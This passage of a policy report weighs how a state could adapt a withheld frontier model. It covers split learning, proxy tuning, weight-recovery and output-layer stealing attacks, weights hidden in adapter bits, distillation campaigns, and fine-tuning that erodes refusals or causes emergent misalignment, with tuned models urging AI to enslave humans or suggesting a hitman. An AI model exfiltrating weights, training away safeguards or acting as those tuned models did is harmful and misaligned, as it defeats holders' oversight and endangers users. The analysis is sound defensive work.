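In *split learning*, the state runs the first few and last few layers on its own machines and the holder runs the real middle layers on its own, so no emulator is needed. For every token, the state's first layers produce a list of numbers called an activation, which the state sends to the holder. The holder runs it through the middle layers and returns the result. The state's last layers then make the prediction, and the state calculates the loss without revealing the correct answer. The gradients travel the same route backwards.

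Splitting the calculation doesn't change its result, so split learning need not reduce the model's quality. It is also fast enough to be practical. Suppose the ministry's 400-billion-weight model uses 16,384 numbers per token at each layer, at two bytes each. Training sends that many numbers between the two sides four times for each token, a total of 131 kilobytes. For the ministry's 600 million tokens, that would be 79 terabytes, which would take about 17 hours to send over a 10-gigabit link. Training under MPC would have required sending about 6 million terabytes.

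However, whoever holds the activations can decode the text from them. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2 after its sixth layer and attacked it from the server's side. Their attacker uses 32 public passages to learn roughly which activations belong to which tokens. It then guesses the text from left to right, runs each guess through its own copy of the first six layers, and keeps the guesses whose activations best match the ones it received.

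| What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | 32-token passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |

The holder can always run this attack, since it supplied the first layers. Keeping the trained version of those layers secret gives the state little protection. Politis and Pappas got these results using the original public layers, even though the client had since trained its own. The likely reason, given in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. A dishonest holder could also make the client's activations easier to decode. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks in which the server does this by sending back false gradients that alter the client's layers.

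GPT-2 is a small model and the passages were short, so the figures may not apply exactly to long judgments. The risk is still serious enough that a state should treat activations as if they were the text, as Politis and Pappas recommend. Split learning without further protection is therefore of little use for police files. The risk doesn't matter if the ministry's judgments are already public, but then the ministry could upload them to the holder instead.

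The state also learns something about the middle layers from their inputs and outputs. It couldn't solve for them with linear equations, as it could for a single matrix in the HE protocol, because they are a stack of nonlinear layers. But distillation requires only matching inputs and outputs, and the ministry would see 600 million tokens' worth of them. It could use the holder's own recipe to train an emulator that the holder never agreed to release.

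### What defences cost

*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) compares split learning and offsite-tuning on the same models and adds defences to both. One defence changes the training loss so that texts with similar meanings no longer produce similar activations. This defence does little early in training, so the two sides also round most of the values they exchange to 8 bits.

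The table shows their results for OPT-1.3B on a set of school science questions. The attack scores measure how much text an attacker's reconstruction shares with the original, where 100 is a perfect copy.

| Method | Accuracy | Attack score in training | Attack score in use | Gigabytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 56.9% | – | – | – |
| Split learning | 61.3% | 94.4 | 92.4 | 13.3 |
| Split learning with defences | 60.2% | 41.1 | 30.5 | 4.1 |
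| Same, training only the last layers | 57.8% | 37.1 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| Offsite-tuning | 59.4% | No data sent | 100 | 3.5 |
| Offsite-tuning, state keeps the outer layers | 59.2% | No data sent | 30.1 | 2.6 |

Offsite-tuning fully protects the data during training but gives no protection afterwards, because the holder runs the finished model and sees every prompt. In the last row, the state keeps the trained outer layers and sends only protected activations to the model's real middle layers. This barely reduces accuracy and keeps the trained layers private, although the holder then can't inspect them.

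Training only the last layers avoids sending gradients between the two sides, but it lost most of the benefit of tuning on this test. It did better on the other three question sets. An attack score of 41 is still bad for a ministry, because a partial reconstruction of a police file may include the names. An attacker who knows about the defence might also do better. Politis and Pappas tested a different defence, which mixes each activation with a decoy. The attacker reconstructed at most 1.48 per cent of passages exactly, but still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of the tokens.

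Shi and colleagues measure what the holder gives away simply as the number of layers it sends, which is four in these split designs. They say an emulator may pose a bigger risk, but leave measuring that risk to future work.

### Steering the outputs

The state can also leave the large model untouched and change only its choice of words. In *proxy tuning*, the state takes a small open model, keeps one copy as it is and trains another on its own data. The difference between the two copies shows what the training changed, and the state adds that difference to the large model's scores. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, write this as

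**p = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned),**

where each s is a list of scores, or logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

Suppose the large model scores "lessee" at 2.0 and "tenant" at 1.5, which gives "lessee" a probability of 62 per cent. The untuned small model scores both at 1.0. After training on the ministry's judgments, the tuned copy scores "lessee" at 0.2 and "tenant" at 1.4. Adding the small model's changes to the large model's scores gives 1.2 for "lessee" and 1.9 for "tenant", so "tenant" now has a probability of 67 per cent.

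The training data never leave the ministry, and the holder sends no weights. However, the ministry needs scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, and the holder has to continue from the token the ministry chooses. If each token needs a 40-millisecond round trip, generating a 500-token passage would include 20 seconds of waiting for messages. The holder also reads the prompts and answers, as with any hosted model.

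Liu and colleagues used 7-billion-weight models to steer Llama 2 70B. On average, this closed 88 per cent of the gap between the raw model and Meta's own chat version. Results on specific tasks varied more:

| Task | Small tuned model alone | Untuned 70B | 70B with proxy tuning | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| School mathematics | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
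| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Steering nearly matched direct tuning on trivia, but on code it barely beat the small model working alone. The method looks better suited to teaching a format than to teaching new skills. Over 99.7 per cent of the steered models' mathematics answers ended in the unusual format that only the small model had learned, which is encouraging for a ministry that wants every draft to follow its courts' layout.

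The untuned models in these tests had never been trained to follow instructions, so they had a lot to gain. A leading commercial model has much less to gain. The closest test of such a model used GPT-3.5, whose supplier released only the five highest log probabilities and didn't let users continue a partial answer. Liu and colleagues could therefore test only multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

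Proxy tuning also requires the small and large models to share a vocabulary so that their scores can be matched. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by comparing predictions for the next byte instead of the next token. Its tests used OLMo 2 models with about a billion weights to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. The combination beat both the base Llama model and the small tuned model. A state could therefore choose whichever open model is best in its own language.

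Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, train a small model to correct the large one. The small model multiplies the large model's probability for each token by a factor, and training adjusts these factors until the product fits the state's text. This should correct the large model's actual mistakes better than the difference between two small models can. But the large model has to process the training text to supply its probabilities, so the holder sees the data. Hiranandani and colleagues point out that commercial models did not provide the necessary logits, and urge suppliers to release them.

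*PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023) gives the data owner access one layer deeper into the model. The holder shares the output layer, which turns the last activation into token scores, and sends the last activation for each prompt. The data owner trains a small add-on to predict the desired words from those activations, then mixes its probabilities with the large model's. The add-on's probabilities get the most weight at the start of a sentence and less towards the end. In training, the holder sees the source sentences but not the desired translations, so the method is useful only if the translations are the secret part.

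### No test at frontier scale

None of these tests used a model close to the leading ones of 2026. The largest downloadable model had 70 billion weights, and the only closed model was GPT-3.5. Companies may have tried more in private. Emulators look hardest to scale up, because even a third of a trillion-weight model is over 300 billion weights, which few holders would want to give away. Split learning and proxy tuning use the real model, so they should scale more easily, but they have not yet been shown to improve a model that is already strong.

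| Method | What the state gets from the holder | What the holder learns about the state's data | Quality in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | Outer layers and an emulator, often with many real layers | The trained layers, then every prompt in use | OPT-1.3B: perplexity 13.15, against 12.52 with full fine-tuning |
| LoRA on a pruned model | Roughly a third of the weights, rounded to 4 bits | The adapter, then every prompt in use | Llama 2 70B: mathematics up from 52% to 57% |
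| Split learning | Outer layers, and the middle's output for every token | Nearly all the text, if the holder attacks the activations | No loss in principle |
| Split learning with defences | Same | Part of the text | OPT-1.3B: at most 1.3 points below plain split learning |
| Output layer and last activations (PEMA) | The output layer and one activation per token | Prompts, but not the desired answers in training | Better English–German translation than the methods it was compared with |
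| Proxy tuning | Scores for the whole vocabulary | No training data, but every prompt and answer in use | Llama 2 70B: 0.4 points below direct tuning on trivia, 14 on mathematics, 18.5 on code |
| Trained reweighting | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | The training text, then every prompt and answer in use | Better than the baselines on four text-generation datasets |

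## Can the base weights leak through fine-tuning?

Emulators and split models deliberately share part of the base model with the state. Enclave training should share none of it, but the justice ministry still receives an adapter and perhaps a log of the run, and it can query the tuned model as often as its contract allows. Even if nobody breaks the hardware, the base weights could leak through those files or the model's answers. The ministry could also train its own model to imitate the answers, without needing the weights.

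### Merged models

The most dangerous thing to export is a merged model, W + BA. Fine-tuning changes a model very little. In the example image model in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026), the change was a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the base weights. A merged model is therefore nearly a copy of W, and the state could run it anywhere and retrain it. A carelessly worded non-release rule might permit its export, because the numbers in the file are not exactly the base weights. Scrambling the weights before export wouldn't help, because the state would still have a working copy if the scrambled model still worked.

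An attacker can recover a model's exact original weights from several LoRA-tuned versions whose adapters have been merged into the weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, using open models so they could check the result. The attacker has only the merged weights, without the separate adapters or training data, and never runs the models.

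To see why this can work, suppose three ministries receive the same secret table of numbers, and each overwrites a different row before publishing it. On every row, at least two of the published tables agree, and the values they share are the original ones. Overwriting one row is a change of rank 1. A LoRA change alters the whole matrix, but it also has low rank. With enough fine-tuned versions, only one shared W fits them all.

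| Base model | Merged versions used | Typical difference from W, one tuned version | Typical difference from W, recovered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on human preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

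(Horwitz and colleagues report the logarithm of the squared error, which for the recovered copies averages −15.9, −17.8, −16.5 and −22.1. The table converts these to errors per weight.)

Storing a weight of 0.01 as a 16-bit number can already shift it by several millionths, so these copies are exact for practical purposes. Recovering Mistral-7B takes under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public website where hobbyists share their models, so the attack doesn't depend on carefully prepared examples.

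Horwitz and colleagues didn't test anything near the size of a leading model, but their method treats each matrix separately, so size alone is unlikely to stop it. They also covered only LoRA, and expect fully fine-tuned models to be the hardest case. They knew of no defence, and a holder can't take back a model it has released. Customers could also pool their versions, for example twelve states with one merged model each.

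Separate adapters don't have this weakness. Each consists of its own B and A and doesn't contain W, so adding or subtracting a hundred adapters only produces combinations of their changes. The holder should therefore keep merged weights in the enclave. The ministry loses almost nothing by this, because the enclave can still merge the adapter internally to run faster.

Even full fine-tuning doesn't require exporting merged weights. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the base weights from the fully tuned ones and keeps the strongest part of the difference as a LoRA adapter. This requires both sets of weights, so the holder or the enclave would have to do it. On questions about financial tables and text, Amazon's Nova Pro scored 89.4 per cent after full fine-tuning and 88.0 per cent with the extracted rank-32 adapter, although the adapter kept only 42 per cent of the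 change, measured by squared size. On another test, one rank-512 adapter only matched the untuned model's score, so each conversion needs checking. The datasets were moderate in size, and the changes from continued pretraining may be much harder to compress.

### How much could an adapter carry?

An adapter made as intended doesn't contain W, but its file leaves a machine where W is readable, and a malicious program could write anything into that file, including W. The file's size limits how much can leak, because a file can't carry more information than it has bits. The rank-16 adapter described earlier is 1/256 the size of the matrices it adapts. If both use 16-bit numbers and the weights can't be compressed, it takes at least 256 exports to carry out all the base matrices. For the ministry's 400-billion-weight model, that means 256 files of about 3 gigabytes each.

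A thief might not need full precision, though, because large models often remain useful when rounded to 4 bits per weight. A higher rank makes each file bigger.

| Adapter rank, for 8,192-wide matrices | Size relative to base matrices | Exports for a 16-bit copy | Exports for a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/256 | 256 | 64 |
| 64 | 1/64 | 64 | 16 |
| 256 | 1/16 | 16 | 4 |

The ranks that suit language training therefore protect the holder least. States could also pool their exports, and every intermediate version that leaves the enclave in readable form counts as an export.

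These are worst cases, in which the program uses every bit to steal the weights. A fixed program that both sides have audited changes the adapter only by gradient steps on the ministry's data. The gradients depend on W, so the adapter carries some trace of it. But each number in the adapter combines the effects of millions of tokens that have passed through many layers, and most of what the adapter stores concerns court decisions.

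Thinking Machines' figure of two bits stored per weight implies that an adapter with 16-bit numbers would use an eighth of its capacity. Even if everything it learned described W, a full 16-bit copy of W would take very roughly 2,000 exports. None of the attacks described here recovers base weights from honestly trained adapters alone.

The ministry still chooses the training data, which gives it some influence over the adapter. An adapter trained very briefly on a handful of examples is little more than a record of a few gradients, so it probably reveals more about W than one trained on 200 million tokens. The approved program can block export until it has processed a minimum amount of text.

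If the state supplies the training code, this protection disappears. Its program could copy a different slice of W into the output file on every run and label it an adapter. The file would be the right size, and each run might take only minutes because the program could skip the training. The holder would catch this by testing whether the adapter improved the model. But the program could instead train a real adapter and hide copied weights in the lowest-order bits of its numbers. If half the bits could be used this way, a 4-bit copy of the model would take 128 rank-16 exports.

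Logs carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Recording one 32-bit loss value per step for 10,000 steps produces 40 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth of the base weights' 800 gigabytes. A log becomes dangerous if the state can choose what the program prints.

### What queries can reveal

A user who can only send prompts and read the results has much less information, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered an entire layer from each of two commercial models this way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

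Carlini and colleagues targeted the output layer. It has many more outputs than inputs, so the token scores it produces can't vary freely. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, the activation is a single number and the output layer's weights are (2, 1, 3), every list of scores is a multiple of those weights, such as (4, 2, 6) or (10, 5, 15). Anyone who sees a few lists can tell that the activation has only one number and that the weights are in the ratio 2:1:3, but not whether the weights are (2, 1, 3) or twice that. In the same way, the attack recovered the output layers of real models only up to an unknown linear transformation.

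With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the output layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. After allowing for the unknown transformation, the typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. They also found the width (how many numbers a model's activations contain) of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that both widths were right. They did not extract those models' output layers, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

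The attack worked because the interface showed users the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let them raise the score of any token they chose, using a setting called logit bias. Together, these features exposed the whole list of scores. According to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers warned suppliers in December 2023. After 90 days Google, and then OpenAI, restricted requests that use both features at once. The attack is still possible, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that the restrictions make it about ten times more expensive. Anthropic didn't offer logit bias, so its models were never vulnerable.

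Two years later, the rest of the model still looks safe from this kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer, because the functions between layers are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but it detects only whether information passes through a narrow bottleneck there and does not recover the weights. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which number format a model uses from a single request. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit scores and GPT-4o used 16-bit ones, which is useful to a competitor but does not reveal the weights.

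The main lesson for a holder is that it should assume that offering proxy tuning reveals the model's output layer. Proxy tuning needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which is even more than Carlini and colleagues started with. If the ministry's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and activations of 16,384 numbers, its output layer has 1.6 billion weights, about 0.4 per cent of the total. The ministry would need roughly 16,400 lists of scores to recover the layer, which it could get by drafting 33 passages of 500 tokens. The holder may accept this, since Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer.

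The holder can block this route almost completely by returning only text and withholding logit bias. With logit bias available, Carlini and colleagues could still reconstruct the scores when the interface showed no probabilities, though they needed more queries. Under these restrictions, the state loses proxy tuning and other legitimate uses of logit bias, such as forcing answers into a fixed format.

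### Imitating the model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. This never recovers the original weights, so it doesn't breach non-release as defined here, but it can copy much of what makes the weights valuable. It requires only access to the model and a large number of well-chosen prompts.

Suppliers say that distillation attacks now happen on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September,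 reports further attacks by seven labs based in China. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

US agencies go further. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies that they say have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and they describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the US government has reasons to play down their progress. Outsiders can't easily measure how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copied answers. But the developers probably found the answers useful, since the campaigns would otherwise be hard to explain.

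Copies also tend to lack the original model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a copy can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

Suppliers have responded mainly by hiding the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. In tests described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, small models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries of it. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers could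 collect by around 90 to 99 per cent.

An adaptation right could reopen this gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated a model into reproducing its hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. A state that can train the model might be able to extract this reasoning more reliably, by teaching the model to write it out in full in every answer. The holder would have to test tuned versions for this.

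A beneficiary state also doesn't need fake accounts. If the ministry has 5,000 staff who each send 50 requests on 250 working days, it collects 62.5 million exchanges a year, almost four times the number in Anthropic's February report. These exchanges would cover a narrower range than a distiller would choose, but they might be enough to train a smaller model for legal drafting.

The usual detection methods are poorly suited to this situation. Anthropic's warning signs include huge volumes of repetitive requests concentrated in a few areas, and a ministry drafting eviction rulings would produce the same pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but customers can be charged for a blocked request. If that rate applies per request, the ministry could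 have up to 62,500 legitimate requests blocked each year.

The American agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A deliberately worse answer in a draft court ruling would do more harm than a refusal, because nobody would know to check it. O'Shei argues that hiding a model's reasoning also has a drawback, because users need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

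If the model runs in an enclave that hides the ministry's prompts from the holder, the holder can't check the traffic for distillation unless both sides agree to run a detector inside the enclave that reports only alarms. Even then, the detector would check the requests but not what the ministry later does with the answers. The holder depends mostly on contract terms and volume limits to guard against distillation by an authorised user.

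It could instead permit some distillation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI and some other developers already offer tools that let business customers create custom-trained versions of their models. Letting the ministry keep a small distilled model would give away some capability but none of the base weights.

### What the safeguards cost the state

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Cost to the state |
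|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter never leaves the enclave in readable form | Theft through exported files | Distillation; leaks through logs | Can't inspect the adapter or use it without the holder's approval |
| Approved training code | Deliberate copying of weights into adapters or logs | Small traces of W in honest adapters; distillation | Must wait for approval of new methods |
| Limits on rank and number of exports | Theft of a full copy within a set period | Theft of part of the model | Fewer updates, and less capacity for language training |
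| Noise or rounding in exported adapters | Data hidden in the last digits | Data hidden in the other digits | Some loss of quality |

The ministry gives up less than it might seem when the adapter stays inside the enclave, because an adapter is useless without the base model it was trained for. The enclave can encrypt the adapter with a key that only approved enclaves can obtain, then store the encrypted copy on the ministry's disks. This gives the ministry a backup that the host can't destroy, though the ministry still needs the holder's cooperation to use it.

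This arrangement also protects the ministry's data from a holder that wants to inspect the adapter. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images an adapter was trained on from its weights alone. Choosing among five sizes between 1 and 1,000, they were right 92 per cent of the time. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies a more worrying attack, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. For police files, confirming that a person's record is among them could do harm. Weight decay, a common technique against overfitting, made almost no difference to the attack's success.

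Approved code is the most important safeguard if adapters do leave. The restriction would hardly affect most ministries, since LoRA training is fairly standard and one audited program could serve every state. It would affect a cyber agency more, because for reinforcement learning the agency would want to write its own program to check the model's work, and that program may change every week. The enclave could run this checker in a separate compartment that has no access to the weights, receives the model's answers and returns only a score. The holder would then need to audit only the boundary between the checker's compartment and the rest of the enclave.

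Export limits are a small burden for a state that updates its adapter occasionally. At four rank-16 exports a year, even a program that used every exported bit for theft would take 16 years to get a 4-bit copy of the model out of the enclave. Twenty states that pooled their exports would need less than a year, so the holder has to set the limit for all beneficiaries together. The ministry's ten trial runs needn't count against the limit if only the final adapter leaves the enclave. The limit is a greater burden for a state that wants a rank-256 adapter for its language, since four exports of that size could carry a 4-bit copy of the whole model.

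Noise is the weakest of the four. Rounding an adapter to 8 bits per number doubles the exports a thief needs and erases anything hidden in the discarded digits, but the ministry would have to test how much quality the adapter loses. Noise can't make a merged model safe to export, because if the noise is small enough for the model to still work, the state has a working copy. Adding noise to the model's scores could prevent extraction of the output layer, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it may make the model less useful. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, limits what an adapter reveals about any single court file but offers no guarantee about the base weights.

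The sensible choice for the justice ministry is an adapter that is produced by an approved program and stays encrypted whenever it is outside the enclave. The ministry would give up very little, because it wants to use the adapter with this model anyway. If a state insists on a readable copy, it should also accept the export limits. If it insists on running its own training code next to readable weights, the holder would have to trust it with the model.

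## Can a state adapt a model without weakening its safeguards?

An adapter that stays encrypted outside the enclave can't leak the base weights, but it can still change how the model responds to requests for help with a weapon. This matters to the holder because withholding the weights protects safeguards as well as a trade secret. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, block abusive users and fix mistakes later. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, anyone who obtains the weights can use fine-tuning to get around the built-in safeguards.

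Customers who can fine-tune a model have some of the power that access to its weights would give them. Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, warned in a policy brief that offering fine-tuning brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. Anyone who can train a model freely can deliberately train away its refusals, so a holder could keep the weights secret and still lose control over how people use the model. The justice ministry does not plan to remove the model's refusals, but well-meaning customers can weaken safeguards too.

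### Ordinary data can erode refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further, so a ministry shouldn't choose these settings only by the quality of the drafts the model produces.

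Those models are long out of date, but small recent ones show a similar problem, which varies by language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless prompts and answers from English into eight other languages. They trained LoRA adapters on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then tried 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language.

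After training on Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. It generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training on a foreign language, so a holder that tested only in English might have concluded that the training had made the model safer. Some models did become more cautious in both languages, although the smallest Qwen model may have just got worse at answering anything. Hawkins and colleagues used an unusually strong LoRA setting, but behaviour also shifted with a milder one.

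Many models have weaker safeguards in smaller languages even before anyone tunes them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, but only 43.9 per cent in languages with little. The holder should therefore test the base model in the state's language first, or it may blame the ministry for a weakness that was already there.

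The model's activations often indicate that such a request is harmful even when the model fails to refuse it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from these activations, and set its threshold using a few examples in the target language. With this classifier, the refusal rate was 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with 33.6 points for the better of two earlier methods. A holder could add a classifier like this without retraining the model.

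### Narrow data can have broad effects

A second problem is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50 per cent.

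These models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, so a test that counts only refusals could miss the change. Training on secure code didn't cause the change, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. They also cite later experiments that produced the same change with subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security.

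The justice ministry's data look less dangerous than the data used in the experiments, which were mostly deliberately bad answers. Many of the ministry's old judgments may rest on law that has since changed, but the courts wrote them in good faith, and they were presumably right at the time. A cyber agency has more reason to worry because its files are full of malicious code.

Models differ enormously in how easily this happens. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, with the same LoRA settings each time. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

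**(r′ − r) / (1 − r).**

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, a rise from 20 to 40 per cent scores 0.25. The table shows scores for five of the models, averaged over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Dangerous content | Deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
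| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Betley and colleagues had found the effect strongest in the newest models they tested, but here the two newest models changed least. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. Gemma 4 looks safe on average, but the average hides a clear increase in deception. When Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, the scores stayed near zero. This is encouraging for a ministry with sound data, although its model might still stop refusing some harmful requests.

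Researchers still debate the cause. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model already contains a pattern of activations that corresponds to a malicious character, and the bad examples strengthen it. Removing this pattern from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to an untuned model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the original model's activations on a test question, before any narrow training, helped predict how badly the tuned model would answer. A holder might therefore be able to find the weak spots of its base model before any state adapts it.

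### Approving data that the holder can't read

The holder would like to read the training data before it approves an adapter. The ministry may refuse because its unpublished files name witnesses and children, and a cyber agency may refuse because its files would reveal which intrusions it has noticed. If the adapter also stays encrypted, the holder has to approve a change to its own model without seeing either the training data or the adapter.

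Even if the holder reads the data, though, training on it can weaken the model's safeguards. The Alpaca dataset would pass any reasonable inspection, but training on it still weakened GPT-3.5's safeguards. The 2023 researchers concluded that checking customers' data raises privacy concerns and may not be enough to keep a model safe.

A program inside the enclave can do part of the checking without showing anyone the files. It could search for instructions on making weapons, or for code with known flaws. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a more ambitious method that scores each training example by how much it degrades the model's safety. In principle, this could also catch examples that look harmless. A criminal court's judgments would probably set off many false alarms, since they describe crimes in detail.

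If the holder could change the checker at will, it could also use it to spy on the state. It could make the checker test whether any file mentions a particular company or embassy, then learn the answer from whether the dataset passed. The state therefore has to audit the checker just as it audits the training program. The list of flagged files should go only to the state, and the holder should learn only whether the final dataset passed.

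The training program can also mix in the holder's own safety examples, which show the model refusing harmful requests. In the 2023 study, training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Mixing in 250 safety examples lowered it only to 21.8 per cent, and using 1,000 did no better, at 22.1 per cent.

The enclave could then repair the finished model. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of such methods. One group of methods resembles the weight subtraction in the Estonian project, but patches the tuned model with the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version. The patch takes seconds and requires no further training, though again only the holder or the enclave could apply it. Seth and colleagues warn against judging a repair by its refusal rate alone, because a model that refuses everything would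 score perfectly. They therefore count refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests separately.

### Testing the tuned model

Testing the finished model is more informative than checking its data, because a test measures the behaviour the holder is worried about. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run such a test without either side revealing its secrets. The model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the auditor's questions on the model and releases a single result. A signed report ties this result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. When people later use the model, the enclave checks the model's fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match that of the model that passed.

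For the ministry, the fingerprint would have to cover the adapter as well as the base model. The holder's key server could then withhold the weight key for any combination of the two that has no passing result.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, in an enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the original model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. A test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost only $290 in the enclave but take one machine a month. The GPU enclaves described earlier lose only a few per cent of their speed during inference, so testing in them should be affordable even for a far larger model.

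Choosing the test questions is harder, because a tuned model can pass standard tests and misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

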